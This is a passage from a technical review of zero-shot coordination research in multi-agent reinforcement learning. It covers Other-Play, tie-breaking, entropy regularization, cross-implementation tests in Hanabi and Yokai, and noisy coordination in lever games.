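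Other-Play rules out only the conventions that change under the symmetries it is given. Agents can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because that rule stays the same however the colours are relabelled. The worst partner among the SAD agents trained with Other-Play had learned exactly this rule.

Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with people. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample was small, and the agents differed in more than the use of Other-Play, but the result suggests that removing private codes helps agents play with partners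 who never trained by the same method.

### Repeat or switch

Hu and colleagues also gave a proof that two designers can do no better than to agree on Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which relies on Other-Play having a single best policy in each task. Some tasks have several that are incompatible with each other.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled. The levers look identical, and so do the agents.

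In the first round the agents can only guess, so they earn 0 on average. If they match, they can use that shared history to earn 1 in the second round, either by both repeating the lever that worked or by both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they can't tell which of them should change levers, so they guess again, for an average of 0. They match in the first round half the time, so either policy earns 0.5 in total on average. When an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they always choose different levers after a match, and their average total is −0.5.

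| Average return over both rounds | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent switches | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing between "repeat" and "switch" is the same problem as choosing between left and right on the narrow road. Relabelling the levers does not help, because the labels stay fixed for the whole episode, so "the same lever as before" means the same thing under any labels. In the experiments, Other-Play learned both policies equally well. Agents from two independent designers would therefore follow different policies half the time and score 0 on average.

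(A third lever makes the task easier, oddly enough. After a match, the other two levers are indistinguishable, so repeating is the only reliable choice. After a miss, exactly one lever remains that nobody has pulled, and both agents can go there.)

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method with a rule for breaking ties:

1. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, up to 32 in the experiments.
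2. A neural network with random weights turns the record of an episode into a number. Both designers use the same network. Before it reads the record, the program replaces the labels by their order of appearance, so that it makes no difference which lever each designer calls lever 1.
3. The program averages this number over many episodes of each policy, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average.

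The numbers can be arbitrary as long as they rank repeating and switching in the same order for both designers. The rule fails if a designer has not trained any policy of the winning kind. If both kinds are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time when a designer trains two policies and almost never with 32. With this addition, the agents came close to the best possible return in cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that the method is optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but have no common labels.

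They then rejected their own solution because it requires designers to agree on the weights of a random network. Designers who can do that could equally agree on a convention such as driving on the left, and zero-shot coordination is about designers who cannot make such arbitrary agreements. They therefore proposed barring shared seeds, parameters and code altogether. They would accept a tie-breaking rule with some natural appeal, such as a preference for simple behaviour, which would favour repeating what worked.

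A second example shows that Other-Play may not produce any good policy for a tie-breaker to choose. One of the two players has an extra task in a third round, which doesn't affect the first two rounds but makes the players distinguishable. Other-Play uses this difference to designate one player to switch levers after a miss while the other stays. The choice of player is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to guess again, but Other-Play never produces that policy because it scores lower in training.

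They also suspected that such ties, not poor training, explained why SAD agents with Other-Play still lost more than 8 points in Hanabi. Later work on a wider class of symmetries fits this suspicion.

### Symmetries of the score

A strict symmetry must leave every transition and reward unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* relaxes this requirement to allow any relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones, even if the game then unfolds differently. Suppose that two agents earn a point immediately if both choose action 0, and a step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a strict symmetry. But without discounting, the two conventions earn the same total reward, and training could produce either.

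Designers do not have to know these relabellings in advance. Each one trains a set of self-play agents, searches for relabellings that keep their scores high, and then runs Other-Play with the relabellings it found. In Hanabi, five agents per method gave these results:

| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO, Other-Play with all 120 colour rearrangements | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
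| IPPO, Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

IPPO, the plain method that performed well in the drone and observer experiments, had a mean score of 4.02 here, but the median pair scored almost nothing, so the mean comes from a few pairs that happened to be compatible. Eleven learned relabellings helped far more than the complete list of colour rearrangements, so most of the remaining clashes probably came from codes that do not depend on colour names.

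The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game. The mean cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mainly because the agents played much worse with their own partners. The method also doesn't solve the game with two levers and two rounds, because it searches only relabellings of actions and observations, and no relabelling of levers turns "repeat" into "switch".

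### Rewarding randomness

Both versions of Other-Play add components to the training algorithm. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) showed that increasing an existing setting, the strength of entropy regularization, can achieve much of the same effect.

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

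$$\text{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Many algorithms, including IPPO, add a small entropy bonus so that agents keep exploring. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets its size.

A private code starts by accident. Alice might hint "blue" slightly more often when Bob's leftmost card is playable. Bob starts to respond, which gives Alice a reason to do it more. A large entropy bonus keeps pushing Alice's choices back towards even, so a slight tendency disappears before Bob can learn it. A hint that is useful to a partner who still acts half at random is much more likely to persist.

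The following payoffs, which both players receive, show how this works.

| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn a return of 2, but agents from different runs average 0 when paired. Against a partner that picks at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.33, while action 3 earns 1. Forkel and colleagues found that all runs settled on compatible policies once $\alpha$ passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

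Forkel and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists in every Dec-POMDP. Above it, training always leads to the same joint policy, whatever the starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers idealised training, with a separate parameter for every action in every situation and exact, infinitely small steps. In an earlier version of the paper, they also claimed the result for ordinary noisy steps. They withdrew that part of the proof after finding a mistake in it, but still believe the claim.

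A policy above the threshold may be close to random and play badly. The remedy is to train with the bonus and then, once training is over, have the agent always take its most probable action. In Hanabi this worked very well:

| Players | Self-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Cross-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Self-play, higher $\alpha$ | Cross-play, higher $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
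| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

(The higher $\alpha$ is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.)

With two players, this ordinary algorithm beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a variant of off-belief learning. Off-belief learning is a specialised method that trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, which prevents them from developing codes.

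### Where the bonus fails

High entropy can also rule out good policies. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal the animal by turning a light on or off without losing points, but this works only if Bob knows the code. She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves 7 if he guesses correctly, or quit and score 1 point. With a high enough $\alpha$, the agents learn to show the animal, the best they can do without an arbitrary code. If showing it takes 8 points instead, a correct guess leaves 2, still better than quitting. But during training Bob acts partly at random and sometimes guesses wrong even when he can see the animal, so Alice learns to quit.

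The method would also fail in the ten-lever game. Against a nearly random partner, each lever with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of about 0.1, and the tenth lever about 0.09, so the agents learn to favour the nine identical levers and match one time in nine. Forkel and colleagues analyse a smaller game with the same structure, in which the policy from high-entropy training earns 1.5 and the best symmetric policy earns 2. A high $\alpha$ stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels but does not make them look for the option that stands out.

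Yokai is harder in practice. In this cooperative card game, players try to group face-down cards by colour by peeking at them, moving them and leaving hints. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai only by setting $\alpha$ so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively.

### How far to trust the critic

Forkel and colleagues tested a second setting that designers rarely think of as having anything to do with coordination. During training, IPPO uses a network called a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares what happened after an action with the critic's prediction, and makes the action more likely if things went better than expected. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the usual way to compute this comparison:

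$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{with} \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the critic's prediction at step $t$, $r_t$ the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The GAE parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one real reward and relies on the critic's predictions for everything after it. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses all the real rewards to the end of the game, which removes the critic's errors but makes the estimate very noisy.

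A critic that by chance rates "blue" slightly above "red" passes this bias on to the agent, so a low $\lambda$ can create arbitrary conventions. For two-player Hanabi with $\alpha = 0.05$, the results were:

| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.45 | 20.09 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

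A designer who chose $\lambda$ by self-play alone would pick 0.8. Compared with 0.9, this setting scores 0.04 points higher in self-play but 8 points lower with partners from other runs.

The individual numbers are uncertain, however. Each row rests on four seeds, and the standard error of the cross-play score at $\lambda = 0.8$ is 7.37. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 15.45 in their main comparison and 22.78 in their test of $\lambda$, without explaining the difference. The standard errors, 1.89 and 0.79, are too small to account for it, but they warn that the usual way of computing standard errors is incorrect because it treats all pairings as independent, although one odd seed affects every pairing it takes part in. The benefit of a higher $\alpha$ is much better supported, because it appears with two to five players and with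 more than one network design.

In all these comparisons, both partners trained with the same settings. Forkel and colleagues also paired Hanabi agents trained with different values of $\alpha$. These agents were almost perfectly compatible when both values were high and close together. Networks without memory needed a much higher $\alpha$ to reach this compatibility than networks with memory.

### Twenty-two versions of one algorithm

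Two firms that agree to use Other-Play will not write the same code. Wolski and colleagues asked whether differences in code harm coordination more than different seeds already do on their own. The ideal test would have several teams each program the method from scratch, but that would be very expensive, so the researchers imitated the variety by changing details of a single program.

They trained agents for Yokai by Other-Play, with IPPO as the underlying algorithm. They began with three kinds of network (GRU and LSTM, which have memory, and one without) and two entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.05. They then varied the GAE parameter, the discount factor, the number of hidden layers, the weight initialization, and the number of batches the data was split into. They also varied whether the learning rate fell during training and whether the sizes of updates and of changes to the critic were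 capped. This produced 22 implementations, each trained with 8 seeds, for a total of 176 joint policies. Each policy took up to nine hours to train.

Eleven implementations scored less than 5 on average in self-play, and Wolski and colleagues discarded them. The other eleven all used networks with memory.

For two implementations $k$ and $m$ with $S$ seeds each, the cross-implementation score is the average over all pairs that take one policy from each:

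$$XIXP(k,m) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} XP(k_i, m_j)$$

Here $k_i$ is the joint policy from seed $i$ of implementation $k$, and $XP$ is the cross-play score defined earlier. With 8 seeds, this covers 64 pairs. The cross-implementation score is the average over all pairs of different implementations. The within-implementation score is the average cross-play between different seeds of the same implementation. If the cross-implementation score is lower than the within-implementation score, the difference in code has harmed coordination beyond any harm from the difference in seed.

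The invented sofa robots can illustrate such harm. Suppose runs A and C used one firm's code and runs B and D another's. Both same-firm pairs scored 8, so the within-implementation score is 8. The four cross-firm pairs scored 1, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The 6-point gap would mean that the code largely determined which convention a robot learned.

Wolski and colleagues found nothing of the kind:

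| | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within implementations | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Across implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The gap is 0.04 points, less than 1% of the score, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The experiment detected no effect, which is what one would expect if the differences in code did no harm.

The null result does not rule out a small effect. If the two means are treated as independent, which is only roughly right because the same agents contribute to both, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.25 to 0.33 points. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of up to 7%, but not with one on the scale of laser tag or early Hanabi.

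Wolski and colleagues computed these intervals using each seed in only one pairing per implementation, which avoids the mistake that Forkel and colleagues had pointed out. This mattered because three of the eight seeds in one implementation had produced noticeably weaker agents. Under the usual scheme, those three would have appeared in 18 of the implementation's 28 pairings and made the whole implementation look bad at coordination.

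### What the null result covers

This finding and the Hanabi result, where a change in the GAE parameter lowered scores by 8 points or more, can both be true because the two experiments measured different things. In Hanabi, both partners had the same poor setting, which made the conventions of every run more arbitrary. In the Yokai study, such a setting would lower scores both within and across implementations, so the gap between the two could stay at zero. Settings may therefore matter a great deal for how well agents cooperate with partners they did not train with, even if it matters little whether those partners share the same settings. That last point calls for some caution, because Hanabi agents with different entropy coefficients cooperated best when their coefficients were close.

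Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and that they do not know whether the result would hold for off-belief learning or Q-learning.

Discarding the weak implementations kept incompetence from affecting the comparison, but it also narrowed the sample. It removed half of the variety the experiment was meant to create, including every network without memory, the kind that needed the most help to become compatible in Hanabi.

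All the variations also changed details of IPPO and kept the same definition of Other-Play, which independent teams could easily define differently. Hu and colleagues count only relabellings of states, actions and observations as symmetries, whereas Treutlein and colleagues also count exchanges of the players. Two firms that each followed a different one of these papers would train on different sets of symmetries while both believing they were using Other-Play, and adjusting the details of one program cannot reproduce this kind of disagreement.

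Finally, all the agents trained on the same game, with the same rules and payoffs. The only part of the task that differed was the discount factor, which can change what an agent should do. Suppose a robot can earn 5 points after 5 steps or 10 points after 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these are worth 4.8 and 8.2 today, so the robot should wait. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth 3.0 and 1.2, so it should take the 5 points. But the discount factor was one of many settings in the experiment, and the overall averages do not isolate its effect. The study is good evidence that ordinary differences in code need not add to the harm from different seeds, but very weak evidence about differences in the task. Other-Play itself relies on an exact match between payoffs, since nine levers that pay 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and so on are no longer interchangeable. Anwar and colleagues developed Noisy Other-Play for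 that case.

### Partners from different algorithms

The designers in these experiments had agreed on a method. According to Wolski and colleagues, Lucas and Allen dropped that assumption in 2022 by pairing agents trained with different coordination algorithms, and proposed a new algorithm, Any-Play, for this harder test. Wolski and colleagues do not study this case because zero-shot coordination assumes an agreed method.

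*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) criticises that restriction. It argues that zero-shot coordination has a general definition, but researchers have drifted towards agents that only have to work with others trained by the same algorithm, without examining how these agents would do with unknown partners such as people. For example, two makers of self-driving cars may well choose different training methods, and their cars would also have to coordinate with human drivers.

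Results within one algorithm also poorly predict results between algorithms. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a matrix of two-player Hanabi scores for several methods, with three seeds each. Agents trained with Other-Play did worse with each other than in self-play, yet they cooperated surprisingly well with agents trained by the same base algorithm without Other-Play. The paper's own agent, R3D2, did better than the other methods with partners from unfamiliar algorithms, and it did best with partners trained by off-belief learning.

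## Levers whose payoffs each agent sees slightly differently

Agents from different Hanabi training runs may interpret a hint differently, but they all trained with the same scoring. Anwar and colleagues dropped the assumption of shared rewards. In their simplest experiment, two agents each choose a lever after seeing different figures for the levers' payoffs. The game lasts one move, and simple arithmetic is enough to show much of the harm this difference can cause.

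### Three levers and two sets of readings

Each agent pulls one of three levers. If both pull the same lever, both receive its payoff. If they pull different levers, both lose 2 points. For every game, the program draws the three payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

The agents do not see these payoffs. Each gets a private reading of every lever, which is the true payoff plus a random error. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation $s$, the noise. These are the numbers from the paper's own illustration:

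| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Agent A's reading | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Agent B's reading | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

If each agent pulls the lever with its highest reading, A pulls lever 2, which is the best lever, and B pulls lever 3, so both lose 2 points. If they had both used B's readings, which are much less accurate than A's, they would both have pulled lever 3 and earned 3.9.

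Anwar and colleagues compare the game to product designers who must agree on the next feature to build. Each designer has a different estimate of what each feature is worth, and they gain little if everyone starts on a different one.

### The same game with two levers

With two levers instead of three, the average return has an exact formula. Suppose that both agents have noise $s$ and pull the lever with the higher reading. Then only the difference between the two levers matters. The true difference has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and each agent's errors add a further $2s^2$ to its reading of that difference. The correlation between the two agents' readings is therefore

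$$r = \frac{8}{8 + 2s^2} = \frac{4}{4 + s^2}$$

The agents pull the same lever if their readings of the difference have the same sign. For two normally distributed quantities with mean 0 and correlation $r$, the probability of this is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A lever pays 5 on average and a mismatch costs 2, which gives $5P - 2(1-P) = 7P - 2$. When the agents match, they have usually also found the better lever, and this adds $2\sqrt{r/\pi}$, or about $1.128\sqrt{r}$. So the mean return is

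$$7P + 1.128\sqrt{r} - 2$$

The last column of the table shows what the agents would earn if both received the same readings, errors included. They would then always match and earn a mean return of $5 + 1.128\sqrt{r}$.

| Noise $s$ | Chance of a match, separate readings | Mean return, separate readings | Mean return, shared readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 5.97 | 6.13 |
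| 0.5 | 0.89 | 5.33 | 6.09 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.58 | 6.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.46 | 5.80 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.23 | 5.42 |

Agents earn more from shared readings with a noise of 5 than from separate readings with a noise of 0.5, so nearly all the damage comes from the difference between their readings rather than their inaccuracy. If the same holds for two firms that build furniture-moving robots, sharing a mediocre simulator could be worth more to them than each having its own good one.

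### Near ties

Most mismatches at low noise happen when the levers are almost equally good. Suppose the left lever pays 6.01 and the right lever pays 6.00. One agent reads these payoffs as 6.02 and 5.99, and the other reads them as 5.99 and 6.01. No reading is off by more than 0.02, and the levers differ by only 0.01 points. But the agents pull different levers, so they lose 2 points instead of earning 6.

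Such ties are rare. For small $s$, the chance of a mismatch is about $0.225s$, and each mismatch loses the agents about 7 points (the average payoff of 5 plus the penalty of 2), so the average loss is about $1.6s$. With a noise of $s = 0.1$, the agents choose different levers in about 2% of games and lose 0.16 points on average. Whether that is a small loss depends on the task. A 2% mismatch rate would be unacceptable for cars choosing which side of the road to drive on.

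Any fixed rule that picks the left lever for some readings and the right lever for others has a boundary between the two. Agents whose readings fall on opposite sides of it will choose different levers, however close together the readings are. A more complex rule has the same problem unless it ignores the readings.

Agents can earn more by ignoring their readings. If both always pull the left lever, their choices always match and they earn 5 on average. This is more than they earn by following their separate readings once the noise exceeds about 0.7, and more than twice as much at a noise of 5.

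But this works only if both agents use the same lever, and in zero-shot coordination the designers cannot agree on one. If each agent has its own arbitrary favourite, they match half the time and earn 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average, less than they would earn by following their readings at any level of noise. The differences in earnings are larger in the original game with three levers. Agents with perfect readings can earn 6.69 on average by pulling the best lever, and agents with an agreed lever earn 5. Agents with arbitrary favourites match one time in three and earn 0.33 on average.

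### Moving the task into the state

The lever game is one case of what Anwar and colleagues call noisy zero-shot coordination (NZSC). In general, the agents might face any one of a set of tasks, each a complete Dec-POMDP. An episode then goes as follows:

1. Chance draws the true environment $E$ from a distribution $P(E)$.
2. Each agent $i$ has a noise model $P(E_i \mid E)$, which gives the probability of each noisy version $E_i$ when the true environment is $E$. Chance draws one version for each agent.
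3. Each agent sees its own version and not the other's.
4. The agents act together in $E$, and the rules of $E$ determine what happens and what they earn.

A designer looks for the policy $\pi_1$ that achieves the highest average return:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ \mathbb{E}_{E,\,E_1,\,E_2}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\big[J(\pi_1(\cdot \mid E_1),\ \pi_2(\cdot \mid E_2),\ E)\big]\Big]$$

The outer average runs over true environments and their noisy versions, and the inner average runs over the policies a partner might have. Both policies also take the two noise models as inputs, though these are not shown in the formula. The agents choose actions based on $E_1$ and $E_2$, but the return $J$ comes from $E$. In ordinary zero-shot coordination, $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E$ are the same.

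Existing algorithms for zero-shot coordination need a single task that everybody knows. Anwar and colleagues therefore combine all the possible tasks into one large Dec-POMDP:

- A state of the large task is a pair $(s, E)$, where $s$ is an ordinary state (here not the noise) and $E$ is the true environment. In the lever game, $E$ is the list of true payoffs.
- At the start, the program draws $E$ from $P(E)$ and then a starting state.
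- Each agent observes whatever it would normally see in $E$, plus its own noisy version of the task.
- After each action, $s$ changes according to the rules of $E$, while $E$ itself stays the same until the episode ends.
- The reward also follows the rules of $E$. The actions and the length of an episode are the same as before.

If the possible tasks have different states, such as houses with different rooms, the large task has to include the states of all of them. Otherwise the list of states would reveal which house the agents are in. (The state should strictly also store the two noisy versions, although the paper's definition lists only $s$ and $E$. If the program drew new errors at every step, an agent could average them out. This makes no difference in a game with one move.)

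The agents are now uncertain only about the state, which is normal in a Dec-POMDP. A robot carrying the back end of a sofa cannot see the stairs, and in the large task it cannot see how slippery they are either. In a longer task, it can revise its estimate of how slippery they are when its feet start to slide.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces this construction to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 turned uncertainty about a game into uncertainty about a hidden variable. Chance draws a "type" for each player at the start, and each player sees only its own. An agent's noisy version of the task is a type in this sense. Anwar and colleagues say that research on multi-agent reinforcement learning had not studied this kind of uncertainty. They apply Harsanyi's idea to agents from separate training runs, which lets existing algorithms run on the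 large task without modification.

### What must still be common knowledge

The distribution of true environments and all the agents' noise models must still be common knowledge, but the true environment and each agent's version of it no longer are.

When agents see the payoffs slightly differently, very little may be common knowledge about the game they are playing, even if both are well informed. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with four equally likely states. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Bob can identify states 1 and 4 but cannot tell 2 from 3. To apply this to levers, suppose the left lever is better only in states 1 and 2. In state 1, both Ann and Bob are certain that the left lever is better. But Ann does not know that Bob is certain, because as far as she can tell the state might be 2, and then Bob would give the left lever only an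 even chance of being better.

Under NZSC, the furniture firms have to agree on how common each degree of slipperiness is and how large each firm's errors tend to be, but no longer on how slippery a given staircase is. Anwar and colleagues consider this to be in the spirit of zero-shot coordination, where designers may share high-level knowledge but not details. An industry standard stating that "friction estimates are usually within 10%" is at least easier to imagine than two competitors exchanging their simulators.

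Small disagreements can reappear at this higher level, though. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a strong or weak newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent must fight or accommodate it without knowing which kind it is. If both kinds enter, the incumbent should fight when the probability of a strong newcomer is below one third and accommodate when it is higher. Two designers who put this probability at 0.32 and 0.35 would expect opposite behaviour from the incumbent.

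In the one-move lever game, if an agent reads $x$ for a lever, the best estimate of the lever's true payoff is $5 + r(x - 5)$, with $r$ as before. The formula pulls every reading towards the average of 5 by the same proportion, so the lever with the highest reading also has the highest estimate. An agent that believes the average is 4, or misjudges the noise, still ranks the levers in the same order. This is unusual, and it makes the game a poor test of how much depends on the shared distributions. Anwar and colleagues test wrong assumptions about these distributions only in a repeated version of the game.

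### Noisy Other-Play

Once a noisy problem has become an ordinary task, any method for zero-shot coordination can be applied to it. For the levers, Anwar and colleagues used Other-Play, with IPPO as the learning algorithm. They call the combination Noisy Other-Play. A training episode of the game with one move has these steps:

1. The program draws three true payoffs.
2. It adds errors to them, separately for each agent.
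3. It shuffles the order of the levers, also separately for each agent, so that A's first lever may be B's third.
4. Each agent sees its own shuffled readings and pulls a lever.
5. The program reverses the shuffling. If both agents pulled the same lever, they receive its true payoff, and otherwise they lose 2 points.

Levers with payoffs of 4.6, 6.0 and 3.9 are not interchangeable, so ordinary Other-Play would find no symmetry among them in that game. But before the draw, all levers are alike, because their payoffs and errors come from the same distributions. Swapping the labels of levers 1 and 2, along with their payoffs, readings and actions, therefore leaves the large task unchanged. This symmetry lets Noisy Other-Play handle levers with payoffs of 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99, as long as the designers know that the differences are due to chance.

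The shuffling makes an agreed lever useless. Agents without this training may rely heavily on labels. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for a signalling game with levers, the strategy Gemini 3 Pro most often wrote put the options in alphabetical order, with apple before orange and blue before red. This rule works only if both players see the same words, and it was also incompatible with the most common strategies of Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

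Without labels, an agent has to choose a lever by its payoff readings. With three levers, pulling the one with the highest reading isn't always best. Suppose the true payoffs are 6.0, 6.1 and 3.0, and the noise is 0.2. If both agents pull the lever with the highest reading, they match only 54% of the time, because they easily confuse the top two levers, and they earn about 2.3 on average. If both pull the worst lever, which they won't confuse with the others, they earn 3.0. The tenth lever in Hu and colleagues' game was likewise easier to coordinate on than the nine slightly better ones.

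A rule that sometimes chooses the low lever also has a boundary, since the agents have to judge when the top two readings are too close together, so the best rule is not obvious. Anwar and colleagues report how much their agents earned and how often they matched, but not which rule they learned.

### Results for the game with one move

The experiment compared self-play with Noisy Other-Play. The main comparison used three noise levels with two trained models per level, and an additional comparison used three models per level. Each training run lasted 20 million steps.

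In the paper's heat maps, agents from self-play coordinated well with themselves but generally poorly with other agents. Agents from Noisy Other-Play coped better with unfamiliar partners, and Anwar and colleagues judge that these agents coordinated optimally when both had the same noise model. "Optimal" here has to mean as good as the readings allow, because training cannot recover information missing from the readings. With two levers and a noise of 5, agents that follow their readings match only 54% of the time.

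Training across many noise levels instead of one made very little difference in this game. Anwar and colleagues explain that agents with only one move cannot exchange information or influence each other. Knowing the noise level also does not change which lever has the highest estimate. *Noisy ZSC* (Anwar, Wan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, also found that ignoring the noise was especially harmful in repeated games.

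### Noise or arbitrary favourites?

In the lever game, the self-play agents failed even though they too had trained with noisy readings. The two groups differed in the shuffling of the levers, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of Other-Play when readings are noisy, not the benefit of training with noise.

The failure of self-play may well have been an ordinary clash of conventions. At a noise of 5, two agents that train together earn 5 points by always pulling the same lever, more than the 2.23 they would earn by using their readings in the game with two levers. Self-play therefore rewards them for settling on an arbitrary favourite, and a separate run may settle on a different one. Agents with different favourites fail when they meet, and more accurate readings would not help because the agents have learned to ignore their readings.

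*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) describes a similar risk in a simulation that rewards agents for conforming. The agents can all settle on the same initial guess without seeing any signal from their neighbours, so the researchers used Other-Play to prevent this. Arbitrary conventions can also form without noise, since IPPO agents from separate runs develop incompatible conventions in Hanabi.

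Noise still matters, because it makes the favourites attractive. With perfect readings, pulling the best of three levers earns 6.69, so self-play rewards agents for using their readings. As the noise grows, always pulling the same lever becomes the better choice. Differences in what the agents see can therefore harm coordination in two ways, by making their readings disagree and by encouraging each team to adopt a private convention.

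The entropy bonus may matter here too. Its coefficient in the lever game was 0.01, the low setting at which Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents had large gaps between self-play and cross-play. A larger bonus might have kept agents from settling on arbitrary favourite levers without any shuffling, because the best reply to a partner that pulls levers at random is the lever with the highest reading, whatever its label.

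Isolating the effect of noise requires holding the training method constant. The results for Noisy Other-Play partly do this, and they show that noisier pairs coordinated less well, as expected from the calculation with two levers. But the experiment did not include agents trained by ordinary Other-Play on exact payoffs and then tested with noisy readings. Including them would have directly tested Anwar and colleagues' argument that agents from standard zero-shot coordination may do poorly when the task is not common knowledge. In the game with one move, these agents would presumably have learned to pull the lever with the highest reading, which is already a good rule for noisy readings, so noisy training might have added very little.

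### One wrong simulator, or many noisy copies

Anwar and colleagues motivate NZSC with the example of designers who each train an agent in their own flawed simulator. In their experiments, however, the agents played millions of games whose payoffs varied. Each agent received its own reading of the payoffs as input but earned the true payoffs, so training could teach it how far to trust a reading.

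A robot trained in a single flawed simulator cannot learn this. If the back stairs always take 40 seconds there and the front stairs 42, the robot gets no evidence that either figure could be wrong. With NZSC, the designer instead trains the robot in many possible houses with realistic errors, then gives it the firm's best estimate of the house where it will work. This is sensible, but the lever experiments do not compare it with training in one wrong simulator or measure the failure it is meant to prevent.

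The calculation with two levers gives a rough estimate of that failure if each simulator leads its agent to the lever with the higher reading. Self-play does not guarantee this, because two robots that both take the slightly slower stairs are also in equilibrium, and neither gains by switching alone. When the difference is tiny, the random seed may decide which stairs they learn to use. Two runs in the same simulator could then also produce robots that use different stairs. Different simulators may therefore add less harm than the calculation suggests, and the least in near ties, which cause most of the mismatches in the calculation.

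The amount of noise also limits what the lever experiments can show about small differences. The noise levels go up to 5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the true payoffs. At that level, the true payoffs account for only 4/29, or 14%, of the variance in the readings, which is closer to guessing than to training in a slightly different environment. At a noise level of 0.5, they account for 94%, which better matches two firms with good but imperfect simulators.

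The assumption that errors are independent is also strong. Two firms may use the same physics engine or published measurements, and shared errors do little harm to coordination, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Alternatively, one firm may consistently overrate a certain kind of lever, and its agent would then clash repeatedly with the same partners.

Finally, two models per noise level give only one pair of agents from separate runs. Two agents that each settle arbitrarily on one of three levers will choose the same one a third of the time, so a single pair can look compatible by luck. Three models would give three pairs, but three is still far fewer than the number of runs Wolski and colleagues used in Yokai.

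### Partners with other training rewards

Anwar and colleagues submitted their preprint on 7 November 2024, and its record shows no revision. No later study seems to have run the missing comparisons, but one has paired agents that each trained on a fixed and different set of payoffs. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, used the kitchen game Overcooked. The real objective there is to deliver orders, which happens too rarely for an untrained agent to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards for useful steps along the way, a technique known as reward shaping:

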